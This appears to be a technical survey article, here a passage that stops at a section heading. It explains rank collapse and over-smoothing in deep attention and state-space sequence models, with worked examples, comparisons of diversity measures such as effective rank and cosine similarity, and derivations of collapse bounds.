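# Rank collapse in deep attention and state-space models, and its effect on robustness

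## How sequence models mix tokens, and what it means for them to lose rank

Rank collapse is the tendency of a deep sequence model to represent every position of its input with nearly the same vector after enough layers. Sequence models, which include today's language models, are neural networks that read an ordered list of items, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image. Their layers pass information between positions by forming weighted sums, and repeating these sums tends to make the positions alike. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that transformers, the dominant family of sequence models, lose the differences between positions extremely fast when reduced to their averaging step. Arangath Joseph, Zeilinger and colleagues (2024), in *Lambda-Skip Connections*, extended the analysis to state-space models (SSMs), a newer family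 that carries a running memory along the sequence. Complete models contain other parts that counteract the collapse, and much of the research is about how well those parts work.

A token is one position in the input sequence, usually a piece of a word in a language model and a patch of the image in a vision model. For each of the n tokens, a layer holds a vector of d numbers. In the language model BERT-base, d is 768. Stacking these vectors as rows gives the n × d token matrix X. Multiplying X by a matrix on the right changes each token separately, while multiplying it by a matrix on the left mixes the tokens with one another, which can make them alike.

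### Attention and recurrence in one form

A transformer mixes its tokens by attention. The layer multiplies X by three learned weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value for each token:

```
Q = X W_Q      K = X W_K      V = X W_V
```

The inner product of token i's query with token j's key gives a score for how much i should take from j. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides them by their sum, one row at a time:

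```
M_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d_k) / Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l / √d_k)

output = M V
```

Here d_k is the length of a key vector, and M is the n-by-n mixing matrix, whose entry M_ij is the weight of token j's value vector in token i's output. M is row-stochastic, meaning that its entries are all positive and each row sums to one, so every output is a weighted average of the value vectors. Most language models also apply a causal mask, which sets the weights on later tokens to zero, so the first token attends only to itself. In practice, a layer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own M, and combines their outputs.

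Softmax gives every visible token a positive weight, however long the sequence. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) concludes from this that repeated mixing can pull the vectors together but never drive them apart. This is true of M alone, but the weight matrix W_V can stretch the differences again, so the outcome for a whole layer depends on both.

A state-space layer looks quite different at first. It goes through the sequence in order and updates a memory vector h_t at each position t. For a single column of X, whose entry at position t is the number x_t, the layer computes

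```
h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t
y_t = C_t h_t
```

where A_t sets how much of the old memory survives, B_t writes the new input into it, and C_t reads out the result. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, treat the best-known SSMs as cases of one such recurrence. In S4 the matrices are the same at every position. Mamba computes them from the current token, which allows the layer to keep some inputs and ignore others.

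There is no mixing matrix in these two lines, but Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, obtained one by unrolling them. Start with an empty memory. After the first token it holds B_1 x_1, after the second A_2 B_1 x_1 + B_2 x_2, and after the third A_3 A_2 B_1 x_1 + A_3 B_2 x_2 + B_3 x_3. Reading each of these out with C_t gives y = M x, with

```
        C_1 B_1              0              0
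M  =    C_2 A_2 B_1          C_2 B_2        0
        C_3 A_3 A_2 B_1      C_3 A_3 B_2    C_3 B_3
```

and in general M_ts = C_t A_t ⋯ A_{s+1} B_s for s ≤ t. The upper triangle is zero because the memory at position t contains nothing from later tokens. The recurrence therefore has the same form as attention, output = M V, with V simply equal to X.

The recurrence does not require the rows of M to sum to one. For example, if the memory is a single number, with B and C equal to 1 and A equal to 1/2, the rows of M are (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1, 0) and (1/4, 1/2, 1), which sum to 1, 1.5 and 1.75. Entries can also be negative, because B and C can have any sign. A state-space layer therefore computes weighted sums rather than the weighted averages that attention computes, so a proof that relies on averaging does not automatically apply to it.

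*Priming* (2026) uses the common form to turn trained transformers into partly recurrent models. If the recurrence can reproduce the attention layer's M, the value weights and later layers can stay unchanged. Newer recurrences also fit this form. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for the previous token's input to the update, which changes the entries of M but keeps it lower-triangular.

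Many current models stack both kinds of layer. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 59 documented releases from 14 model lineages and found that these layer-by-layer hybrids are becoming more common, although direct retrieval of tokens by attention persists among the strongest open models. According to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), the largest Qwen3.5 model has 60 mixing layers, of which 15 use full softmax attention, and the 56-billion-parameter Nemotron-H has 54 Mamba-2 layers and 10 attention layers. A theory of collapse that covers only attention would therefore leave out most of the mixing layers in both models.

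### The parts that do not mix

Four other components sit around the mixing step.

- A **skip connection** adds the layer's input to its output, giving X + M V in place of M V. The layer then amends the token vectors and does not replace them.
- **LayerNorm** brings each token vector to a standard size. It subtracts the mean of the vector's own d entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Some versions leave out the subtraction, including the one that Arangath Joseph and colleagues analyse.
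- A **feed-forward layer**, or MLP, is a small nonlinear network that processes each token separately, with the same weights for all of them. Transformers alternate it with attention, and Mamba-3 alternates it with its recurrence.
- A **gate** multiplies each entry of a layer's output by a number that the model computes from the layer's input, so that a value near zero shuts the entry off. Mamba has gates, and so do the full attention layers of Qwen3.5.

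None of the four moves information between tokens. Each applies the same rule to every token, which matters once the tokens are identical.

### Two kinds of rank one

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a linear combination of the others. A token matrix with a thousand rows and 768 columns can have a rank of up to 768. At rank one, every row is a multiple of a single vector c, so X = u cᵀ, where u lists the n multipliers. *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs* (2026) points out that one nonzero row and one nonzero column determine the rest of such a matrix, so it holds very little information.

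In a rank-one matrix, every row is a multiple of one shared row. If the multipliers are all equal, the rows are identical, as in (3, 2), (3, 2), (3, 2). If they differ, the rows are only proportional, as in (3, 2), (6, 4), (−3, −2), and a later layer can still tell the three tokens apart by their length and sign. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (Cirrincione, 2026) separates the two cases using the affine rank, which is the rank of the matrix after its first row is subtracted from every row. The affine rank is zero for the identical rows and one for the proportional rows.

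The literature often conflates identical rows with proportional rows. Dong and colleagues prove convergence to a matrix with identical rows. Cirrincione summarises that result as the tokens converging to "a single direction", which would also fit proportional rows. Arangath Joseph and colleagues begin with convergence to a "uniform token", later define collapse by proportional vectors, and then measure it with the token deviation μ(X), the size of what remains after subtracting the mean token from every row. That measure reaches zero only when the rows are identical. The distinction matters less in their setting because their LayerNorm gives every row length one, and proportional rows of equal length can differ only in sign. Without normalisation, proportional rows can also differ in length.

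Some papers distinguish tokens becoming identical from tokens becoming merely proportional. *Simplifying the Theory on Over-Smoothing* (Roth, 2024) studies graph neural networks, which mix the vectors of neighbouring nodes much as attention mixes tokens. It says that rank collapse occurs when the matrix of node vectors, rescaled to unit size, approaches rank-one matrices of any kind. Over-smoothing is the special case in which the rows become identical, or differ only by a factor that depends on a node's number of neighbours. *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing* (Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner, 2024) shows that both limits can occur in a simplified transformer with a skip connection and with M and the weights held fixed across layers. The eigenvalues of M and the weight matrices determine whether the tokens end up identical or only proportional.

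Papers on transformers mostly use "over-smoothing" more loosely than Roth does, to mean that tokens become more similar from layer to layer, whether or not this ends in rank collapse. The looser sense is useful for trained models because they have a finite number of layers, so their tokens can become more similar without fully collapsing.

### Three tokens and four layers

A small calculation shows the process at work. Take three tokens in two dimensions, (8, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 2), and a mixing matrix that gives each token half of its own vector and a quarter of each of the others:

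```
        1/2   1/4   1/4
M  =    1/4   1/2   1/4
        1/4   1/4   1/2
```

Apply it again and again, with no weights and no skip connection.

| Layers passed | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (8, 0) | (0, 4) | (1, 2) |
| 1 | (4.250, 1.500) | (2.250, 2.500) | (2.500, 2.000) |
| 2 | (3.313, 1.875) | (2.813, 2.125) | (2.875, 2.000) |
| 4 | (3.020, 1.992) | (2.988, 2.008) | (2.992, 2.000) |

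Each layer keeps the mean token, (3, 2), fixed and shrinks every token's distance from it to a quarter of what it was. The first two tokens start 8.9 apart and are 0.035 apart after four layers.

Because M is invertible, this token matrix still has rank two after four layers, and would after any number of layers. Arangath Joseph and colleagues make the same point about real networks, whose outputs have full rank with probability one at any finite depth. "Collapse" therefore means that the matrix approaches a rank-one matrix, and detecting it requires measuring how close the two are rather than counting independent rows.

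The product of the four layers' mixing matrices has 0.336 on its diagonal and 0.332 everywhere else, which is close to the limiting matrix, whose entries are all 1/3 and which has rank one. *Aggregation Dispersion* (2026) contains the general fact that a row-stochastic matrix of rank one must have equal rows, so its product with any X has identical rows. A product of attention matrices therefore collapses to rank one exactly when it makes the tokens identical for every input.

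Without the condition on the row sums, the token matrix can approach rank one without the tokens becoming equal. If the rows of M are (1/2, 1/4, 1/8), (1/4, 1/2, 1/8) and (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), four layers take the same three tokens to about (2.85, 1.66), (2.82, 1.68) and (5.65, 3.33). The matrix is again close to rank one, but the third token is about twice as long as the other two and remains so at any greater depth.

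Actual attention is less regular than this, because M depends on X and changes from layer to layer. This dependence can speed up the collapse. Similar tokens produce similar queries, which give M similar rows, and those rows make the tokens even more similar. Dong and colleagues base their proof on this feedback.

### Why identical tokens matter

A model cannot treat two positions differently if they have the same vector. A language model predicts each next token from the vector at the current position, so if all the vectors are identical, it makes the same prediction everywhere. A classifier that needs only one answer for a whole image is less affected, because a single shared vector can still carry information about the image.

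For attention, the loss is also permanent. Any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, and the skip connection, LayerNorm, feed-forward layer and gate all map equal inputs to equal outputs. A recurrence can make identical tokens differ again. The small state-space matrix from earlier multiplies them by its row sums of 1, 1.5 and 1.75, which gives them different lengths. But those lengths depend only on each token's position in the sequence, so they don't restore its original content.

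Partial collapse leaves small differences between token representations, and its effect on robustness, a model's ability to stay accurate when noise corrupts the input or an adversary alters it, is not obvious. Averaging dilutes a disturbance in any one token, but it also shrinks the differences the model needs, so even a small disturbance might obscure them. Experiments that test whether collapse makes models more fragile in practice have to isolate it from other causes. Wang and colleagues, for example, attribute the weaknesses they found in SSMs to the fading influence of distant tokens.

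## Measuring how different the tokens still are

Exact rank is a poor measure of collapse because a token matrix almost always keeps full rank at any finite depth. It loses full rank only if its entries satisfy an exact equation, such as a determinant of zero, and a tiny random change would undo that.

The rank of X is the number of its singular values, σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ …, that are not zero. Each singular value measures how much of X lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions. Rounding errors can make a value that should be zero slightly positive, so software counts only the values above a threshold. For 32-bit numbers, *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) quotes a common threshold of about 10⁻⁷ times the largest singular value times the larger dimension of the matrix. By that rule, the three-token example has rank two for ten layers and rank one from the eleventh, although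 every layer applies the same operation. Papers on collapse therefore use measures that fall gradually.

### Distances and angles

As a formula, with x̄ for the mean token, the token deviation is

```
μ(X) = ‖X − 1 x̄ᵀ‖_F = √( Σ_i ‖x_i − x̄‖² )
```

Here 1 is a column of n ones, and the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Dong and colleagues use a different norm in their proof. They sum the absolute values in each column and each row, multiply the largest column sum by the largest row sum, and take the square root of the product. Their bounds are therefore not directly comparable with μ, but both measures are zero exactly when all tokens are identical.

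Multiplying X by ten multiplies μ by ten. A network that shrinks all its vectors thus drives μ to zero without making the tokens any more alike in proportion to their length, and a network that magnifies them can hide a real collapse. Zhang, Higham and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?*, raise this objection against distance measures generally. The normalised pairwise distance of Wang and colleagues avoids it by dividing by the total squared length:

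```
E(X) = Σ_{i≠j} ‖x_i − x_j‖² / ( 2(n−1) Σ_i ‖x_i‖² )
```

The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. Expanding the squares connects E to μ:

```
Σ_{i≠j} ‖x_i − x_j‖²  =  2n Σ_i ‖x_i‖² − 2 ‖Σ_i x_i‖²
                      =  2n ( Σ_i ‖x_i‖² − n ‖x̄‖² )
                      =  2n μ(X)²

so   μ(X)² / ‖X‖_F²  =  E(X) (n−1)/n
```

For a thousand tokens the factor (n−1)/n is 0.999, so E and the squared relative deviation are practically the same number.

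Other papers measure angles. The average cosine similarity is

```
c(X) = 1/(n(n−1)) · Σ_{i≠j} (x_i · x_j) / (‖x_i‖ ‖x_j‖)
```

*A Comparative Analysis of Contextual Representation Flow in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (Hoang, Do and colleagues, 2025) calls this measure inter-token similarity, and *KiteNorm* (Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues, 2026) calls it token alignment. *KiteNorm* defines it theoretically using expectations over random initial weights, but computes it from the actual vectors for trained networks.

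If every token has the same length r, then ‖x_i − x_j‖² = 2r²(1 − cos θ_ij), where θ_ij is the angle between the two tokens. Putting this into E cancels r and leaves

```
E(X) = 1 − c(X)        (all tokens of equal length)
```

In the setting of Arangath Joseph and colleagues, LayerNorm gives every token length one, so μ² equals (n−1)(1 − c). Trochelmann and colleagues report that the various collapse measures behave similarly in practice, as one would expect wherever normalisation keeps the token lengths close together.

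With unequal lengths the formula becomes

```
E(X) = 1 − Σ_{i≠j} x_i · x_j / ( (n−1) Σ_i ‖x_i‖² )
```

and long tokens count for more than short ones, whereas c weights every pair equally. One very long token is enough to break the agreement. Take a hundred tokens, the first of length 1,000 and the other 99 of length one, all perpendicular to the first. If those 99 are identical, c is 0.98, close to total collapse, while E is 0.9999, close to no collapse at all. If the 99 are instead perpendicular to one another, c is 0 and E is 1. E barely notices the change because the first token supplies nearly all of the squared length. Leaving that token out fixes the problem: E is then 0 for the identical tokens and 1 for the perpendicular ones.

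Many trained language models give their first token a vector of enormous length, so two studies of the same model can get different results just because one of them excluded that token.

### Graded versions of rank

Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a real-valued extension of rank. It divides the singular values by their sum, treats the results as probabilities, and takes the exponential of their entropy:

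```
p_k = σ_k / Σ_j σ_j

effective rank = exp( − Σ_k p_k log p_k )
```

If a matrix has r equal nonzero singular values and the rest are zero, its effective rank is r. If the r nonzero values are unequal, its effective rank is less than r. Garrido and colleagues' RankMe uses the same formula, with a tiny constant added to each p_k for numerical stability.

Suppose the singular values are 10, 1, 1 and 1, so the rank is 4. Dividing the singular values by their sum gives the probabilities 10/13, 1/13, 1/13 and 1/13. Their entropy is 0.794, so the effective rank is exp(0.794), or about 2.2. The three weak directions together add about 1.2 to the effective rank, although each is only a tenth as strong as the main one.

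How much weak directions count depends on the formula. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, square the singular values before taking the entropy, which favours the largest. *Force without transmission* (2026) uses the sum of the squares divided by the largest square. The names do not help, since "stable rank" stands for two different formulas:

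| Formula | Value for 10, 1, 1, 1 | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Number of nonzero σ | 4 | The ordinary rank |
| exp(entropy of σ_k / Σσ) | 2.21 | Effective rank, RankMe |
| (Σσ)² / Σσ² | 1.64 | "Stable rank" in Zhang and colleagues |
| exp(entropy of σ_k² / Σσ²) | 1.18 | Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report the entropy itself |
| Σσ² / σ_1² | 1.03 | "Numerical rank" in Zhang and colleagues, "stable rank" in *Force without transmission* |

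Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues call σ_1²/Σσ², the reciprocal of the last quantity, anisotropy. The last quantity also gives the distance to rank one. With X scaled so that σ_1 is 1, its distance in the Frobenius norm from the nearest rank-one matrix is √(Σσ²/σ_1² − 1), or 0.17 here. Roth bases a test for rank collapse on distance from rank one, and *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs* gives an approximation that takes less computation because it builds the comparison matrix from one row and one column of X instead of computing singular vectors.

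Measurements also differ in whether they subtract the mean token first. *Force without transmission* subtracts it, as does *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026), which computes effective rank from a covariance matrix. A centred rank measures how many directions the tokens differ in, not how much they differ, so on its own it cannot detect tokens that converge evenly on their mean. In the three-token example, every layer shrinks all deviations from the mean to a quarter of their size without changing their relative proportions. The effective rank is therefore 1.48 at every depth with centring, but falls from 1.92 to 1.02 in four layers without it. If the tokens are exactly identical, the centred rank is undefined because the calculation divides zero by zero.

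### Cases that separate the measures

The measures agree on easy cases. These are harder:

| Tokens | μ | E | Average cosine | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-token example, at the start | 6.78 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 1.92 |
| The same after four layers | 0.026 | 0.00003 | 0.99998 | 1.02 |
| Large shared offset: (100, 1, 0, 0), (100, 0, 1, 0), (100, 0, 0, 1) | 1.41 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 1.07 |
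| Proportional: (3, 2), (6, 4), (9, 6) | 5.10 | 0.21 | 1 | 1 |
| One token of length 1,000 and 99 identical ones | 995 | 0.9999 | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| One token of length 1,000 and 99 perpendicular ones | 995 | 1 | 0 | 2.05 |

A layer that ignores the first coordinate can perfectly separate the tokens with a shared offset, since their other three coordinates are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). However, these tokens look collapsed by every scale-free measure in the table. After subtracting the mean token, their average cosine is −1/2 and their effective rank is 2, the most three centred tokens can have. LayerNorm does not subtract the mean token, so the offset remains until a weight matrix cancels it.

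The proportional tokens are exactly rank one and their cosine is 1, but μ is well above zero, so they count as collapsed under only one of the two definitions. If one token points the opposite way, as in (3, 2), (6, 4) and (−3, −2), the rank is still one but the average cosine drops to −1/3, so a low average cosine does not rule out rank one.

A very long token distorts the rank measures as well. In the last row of the table the hundred tokens are all perpendicular, which is as different as directions can be, and the exact rank is 100. The effective rank is about 2, and Σσ²/σ_1² is 1.0001. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that this has to happen. Write M for the squared length of the long token x_0, R for the summed squared lengths of all the others, and α for the average of cos²θ_i, weighted by squared length, where θ_i is the angle between x_0 and token i. Then

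```
σ_1² ≥ M + αR
```

The squared first singular value, σ_1², is the largest value of ‖Xv‖² over unit vectors v. Choosing v along x_0 gives M + αR, so σ_1² is at least that large. When M is far larger than R, the first singular value must therefore dominate, whatever the other tokens look like. A single outlier can thus produce a low effective rank without any averaging between tokens.

The most systematic comparison of how well these measures track performance comes from graph networks. Zhang and colleagues trained two kinds of graph network at eight depths, from 2 to 24 layers, on seven datasets, and correlated the logarithm of each measure with accuracy. The average correlation was 0.91 for effective rank minus one, 0.40 for the Dirichlet energy (a sum of squared distances between neighbouring nodes) divided by the squared size of the matrix, and 0.16 for a cosine-based distance between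 neighbouring nodes.

One of their distance measures equals μ² when the mixing matrices are row-stochastic, as they are in graph attention networks. In those networks, it correlated negatively with accuracy on all seven datasets, with correlations between −0.72 and −0.96, so the deviation tended to be larger in the networks that performed worse. This is strong evidence against using the unnormalised μ as a measure of model quality, but the evidence is weaker for transformers because these graph networks had no LayerNorm to constrain the token lengths.

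High diversity does not guarantee quality either. *Exploring Oversmoothing with Householder Matrices* (2026) describes a 128-layer graph network whose test accuracy became very low even though its effective rank and Dirichlet energy stayed high. Its nodes remained far apart, but their differences did not help to classify them.

### Similar tokens can still carry information

After four layers the tokens of the three-token example are nearly equal, but the original tokens can still be recovered by multiplying the deviations from (3, 2) by 256 and adding (3, 2) back. For example, the first token is exactly (3 + 5/256, 2 − 2/256), which gives (8, 0). Recovery is possible after any finite number of layers, as long as the mixing matrix is invertible and the arithmetic is exact. If the values are rounded to three decimals, the same calculation gives (8.12, −0.05), and each further layer makes the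 error about four times as large.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) claims that whole language models are injective, meaning that they never map two different inputs to the same output. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) objects that attention, normalisation and the linear maps in feed-forward layers are not injective on arbitrary inputs, but accepts that models are invertible on the inputs they actually receive. The two positions are compatible if the first concerns real text, since a function can map some vectors to the same output without doing so for any two that real text produces. Neither position implies that the next layer can easily use the differences that remain.

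A linear probe tests more directly whether the vectors still hold usable information. The researcher freezes the model, collects one layer's vectors for many inputs, and trains a linear classifier to predict some property from them. The classifier's accuracy on new inputs shows how much of that property a linear map can extract. Hoang and colleagues gave models long lists of key-value pairs, or several documents and a question, and trained a probe on the last token's vector at each layer, with 20,000 training examples. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, a transformer, accuracy peaked around layer 10 of 32, where the average cosine similarity was already about 0.9, so the probe could still extract the answer despite the high similarity.

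For the tokens with a shared offset, a probe needs only the weights (0, 1, 0, 0) to pick out the first token. For the three-token example after four layers, it needs weights 256 times as large as at the start, which would magnify any error in the vectors 256 times. Cosine similarity is almost the same in both cases, so it does not show that the second requires much larger weights.

A probe on the last token tests whether information has reached that position. A model whose tokens are all identical could pass, since one shared vector can hold the answer. To test whether the tokens still differ, the probe must predict something that varies along the sequence, such as which word stood at each position. A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information it extracts. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained small transformers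 on tasks such as addition and sorting, and found stages of training at which a probe could extract the correct output token but the model could not yet produce it.

Token similarity can even be useful. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) reports that some attention heads collapse tokens into arrangements that help with the task. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* treats over-smoothing as a problem only when the tokens lose enough discriminative power or converge completely. A similarity score is therefore evidence of harm only when a probe or task result supports it.

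### Phenomena with similar names

**Anisotropy** means that vectors crowd around a common direction instead of spreading evenly. The tokens with a shared offset and the tokens of a collapsed sequence are both anisotropic, so a high cosine alone cannot distinguish them. Comparing tokens from unrelated texts helps because attention and state-space layers do not mix separate sequences. If tokens from different texts are as similar as tokens from the same text, mixing alone does not explain the similarity.

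Low-rank and low-entropy attention are properties of the mixing matrix M, whereas rank collapse is a property of the token matrix X. Dong and colleagues make this distinction explicitly. The entropy of an attention row measures how widely its weight is spread across the tokens. If every token attends only to itself, M is the identity matrix, which has zero entropy and full rank, and the tokens do not mix. If every token attends only to the first, the entropy is again zero, but M has rank one and the output rows are identical. Uniform attention also has rank one, but with the highest possible entropy. Low entropy is therefore not evidence that the tokens are becoming alike, or that they are staying distinct. Tokens can also become more alike when M has full rank, as they do in the three-token example, where the mixing matrix is invertible.

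Neural collapse concerns the final vectors that a classifier produces late in training, one per example. Vectors from the same class gather around their class mean, while the means of different classes stay well apart, so the classes remain easy to separate.

Dimensional collapse is the easiest of these to confuse with rank collapse, because papers measure both with effective rank. The measurements differ in what the rows of the matrix represent. Garrido and colleagues use one vector per image, for 25,600 images, and Billa uses vectors from 200 examples of a task, so neither result measures how diverse the tokens within one sequence are. A model could give every token in a text the same vector but use a different vector for each text, which would be complete rank collapse with no dimensional collapse. It could also produce the same set of well-separated token vectors for every text, so that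 the tokens were diverse within each sequence but every text had the same average vector.

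## Why stacked attention layers make tokens alike

Dong and colleagues proved their theorem for a network of attention layers with no skip connections or feed-forward layers, in which every token can attend to every other. Such a network can collapse much faster than one that averages with a fixed matrix, because similar tokens and similar rows of M reinforce each other.

### The cubic bound

Write the token matrix as X = 1 x̄ᵀ + R, where R holds each token's deviation from the mean token x̄. With W = W_Q W_Kᵀ, the attention scores before division by √d_k are

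```
X W Xᵀ  =  (x̄ᵀ W x̄) 1 1ᵀ  +  (R W x̄) 1ᵀ  +  1 (R Wᵀ x̄)ᵀ  +  R W Rᵀ
```

Adding the same number to every score in a row does not change the row's softmax. The terms (x̄ᵀ W x̄) 1 1ᵀ and (R W x̄) 1ᵀ do only this, so they drop out. The term 1 (R Wᵀ x̄)ᵀ can raise some tokens' scores relative to others, but it adds the same values to every row, so only R W Rᵀ can make the rows of M differ.

If R W Rᵀ were zero, every row of M would be the same list of weights qᵀ, and the layer would make all tokens identical in one step. When R W Rᵀ is small but not zero, M is 1 qᵀ plus a correction whose size is proportional to the square of R. The layer then mixes the tokens as follows:

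```
M X  =  1 x̄ᵀ + M R  =  1 (x̄ᵀ + qᵀR)  +  (M − 1 qᵀ) R
```

The part 1 (x̄ᵀ + qᵀR) has identical rows. What is left of the differences is (M − 1 qᵀ) R, which contains R three times, twice through the scores and once through the values. Multiplying by W_V changes the size of this remainder but not its dependence on R. This gives the bound

```
‖R_new‖ ≤ c ‖R‖³          c = 4β / √d_k
```

where β is an upper limit on the size of W times the size of W_V, and ‖·‖ is the row-and-column norm from the theorem. Applying the bound L times gives

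```
‖R_L‖ ≤ (√c ‖R_0‖)^(3^L) / √c
```

The exponent 3^L itself grows exponentially with depth, which is why Dong and colleagues call the collapse doubly exponential. With c = 1, the numbers are:

| Layers passed | Fixed averaging that halves the deviation | Cubic bound, starting at 0.5 | Cubic bound, starting at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.002 | 512 |
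| 3 | 0.063 | 0.000000007 | 134,000,000 |

### Small weights and small deviations

With a starting value of 2, the bound is uninformative, because it guarantees collapse only if √c ‖R_0‖ is below 1. The weights and the initial deviation must therefore be small enough together. The proof also replaces e^δ with 1 + 2δ, where δ is a difference between scores, which is valid only for δ up to about 1.26.

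Two tokens are enough to show what happens on either side of the condition. Let them be (1, r) and (1, −r), let queries and keys read only the second coordinate, and let the values be the tokens themselves. Each token then has the score r² with itself and −r² with the other, so the layer replaces r by

```
r_new = r (e^(r²) − e^(−r²)) / (e^(r²) + e^(−r²)) = r tanh(r²)
```

For small r this is almost exactly r³. Starting at 0.5, r falls to 0.12, 0.0018 and 0.000000006 in three layers. Starting at 2, it falls only to 1.996 after three layers, because each token's attention weight on the other is about 0.0003. It takes over a hundred layers to reach 1, then only five more to fall below 10⁻¹⁰. The theorem's bound for this layer is 8r³, which is too loose to guarantee the collapse from 0.5.

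Larger value weights can prevent the collapse. If the layer also doubles its output, tokens that start at r = 1 move apart faster than attention pulls them together. Their second coordinates have opposite signs and settle at about 0.75 times the size of the first, so the tokens stay different even relative to their length.

The condition is hard to meet at realistic sizes. For 128 tokens of 768 entries each, where the entries are independent and have a typical size of one, as they would after LayerNorm, the deviation in the theorem's norm is above 200, so c would have to be below 0.000025. Yet when Dong and colleagues removed the skip connections from BERT, Albert and XLNet and fed them 128-token excerpts from Wikipedia biographies, all three collapsed rapidly, before and after training. The cubic bound probably explains only the last stage of such a collapse. Ordinary averaging can first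 bring the tokens close enough for the feedback to dominate.

### Many heads, many paths

A layer with H heads adds up H outputs, each with its own mixing matrix and weights. The bound survives with c multiplied by H, since the deviation of a sum is at most the sum of the deviations. Dong and colleagues also expand the whole network into paths, where a path picks one head in each layer:

```
X_L = Σ_paths (M_hL ⋯ M_h1) X (W_h1 ⋯ W_hL)
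```

Here W_h combines head h's value weights with the weights that merge the heads. Every path is a single-head network with its own row-stochastic mixing matrix. The paths depend on one another, because each M is computed from the full token matrix that reaches its layer. A network with 12 layers of 12 heads has about 9 trillion paths, but this number grows only exponentially with depth, too slowly to offset a doubly exponential loss in each path.

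A skip connection lets a path bypass a layer, so paths can be shorter than the network is deep. A network with 12 layers of 12 heads each has 23 trillion paths, with an average length of 11, and only 144 of them pass through exactly one head. If long paths lose the differences between tokens, those few short ones should preserve much of the difference that remains in the output.

Dong and colleagues tested this on three small six-layer transformers. One memorised random yes-or-no labels for the words of 500 sentences, one sorted eight letters, and one decided which of ten points lie on the edge of the set. After training each network normally, they measured its accuracy using only randomly chosen paths of a given length. Paths of length one achieved accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing. The result fits the theory, but long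 paths may still be useful, because a path could correct the output of the others without being accurate alone.

### Masks slow the collapse

The argument from softmax fails under a causal mask, as Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*. When all scores are equal, the rows of a full attention matrix are identical. Under a causal mask, however, row i averages only the first i tokens, so the rows still differ and one layer cannot make the tokens equal.

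With a causal mask and values equal to the tokens, the first token never changes, and each layer moves the second some fraction of the way towards it. As the tokens become alike, their scores even out and this fraction approaches one half. The distance between the two then halves with each layer, without accelerating further. Differences across the whole sequence eventually shrink at the same rate. *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (Li and Yao, 2026) derives eigenvalues that reduce to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on for causal attention with equal scores, and the second largest determines how quickly differences vanish. Most language models use a causal mask, so the doubly exponential theorem does not describe them. Their attention layers alone still make tokens alike, but at an ordinary exponential rate.

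Wu and colleagues prove such a rate for a wide class of masks. They treat the mask as a graph with an arrow from token j to token i if i may attend to j. The graph must contain a centre, a token that can influence all others directly or through intermediate tokens. Its radius r is the number of layers that this influence needs to reach the farthest token. If each token can attend to itself, the query and key weights are bounded, and the product of the value matrices stays bounded at every depth, then

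```
μ(X_t) ≤ C (1 − ε^r)^(t/r)
```

after t layers, where ε is the smallest attention weight that the mask and weights allow. The tokens need not start close together. The two-token layer that doubles its output escapes the theorem because its value matrices multiply to 2^t, which is unbounded.

A causal mask has radius one, since every token attends directly to the first. A sliding window, in which tokens attend only to nearby positions, has a larger radius, so the upper bound falls more slowly. Wu and colleagues conclude that local attention slows rank collapse. However, a more slowly falling upper bound does not prove that collapse itself is slower, and the effect depends on the direction of the window.

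Suppose each token averages itself and the 100 tokens before it. The mixing matrix is triangular, and its two largest eigenvalues are still 1 and 1/2, so the collapse eventually proceeds as fast as without the window. But it takes longer to reach that rate. In a sequence of 1,001 tokens, the first token needs ten layers to influence the last, which is a substantial part of the depth of many models. A window that reaches 50 tokens in both directions also slows the eventual rate of collapse. Differences between the two ends of the sequence then even out by diffusion, and halving them takes more than a hundred layers.

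Local masks slow the collapse, but they also slow the exchange of information between distant tokens. Wu and colleagues note that in the known proofs that a masked transformer can approximate any sequence function, the model needs at least as many layers as the longest distance between two tokens in the attention graph.

Changing how the weights are normalised does not remove the fast rate in full attention. In *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis*, Lapenna and Fioresi (2026) again obtain a doubly exponential bound for attention matrices whose rows and columns both sum to one, although these matrices preserved rank better than softmax in their experiments.

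### Collapse as the context grows

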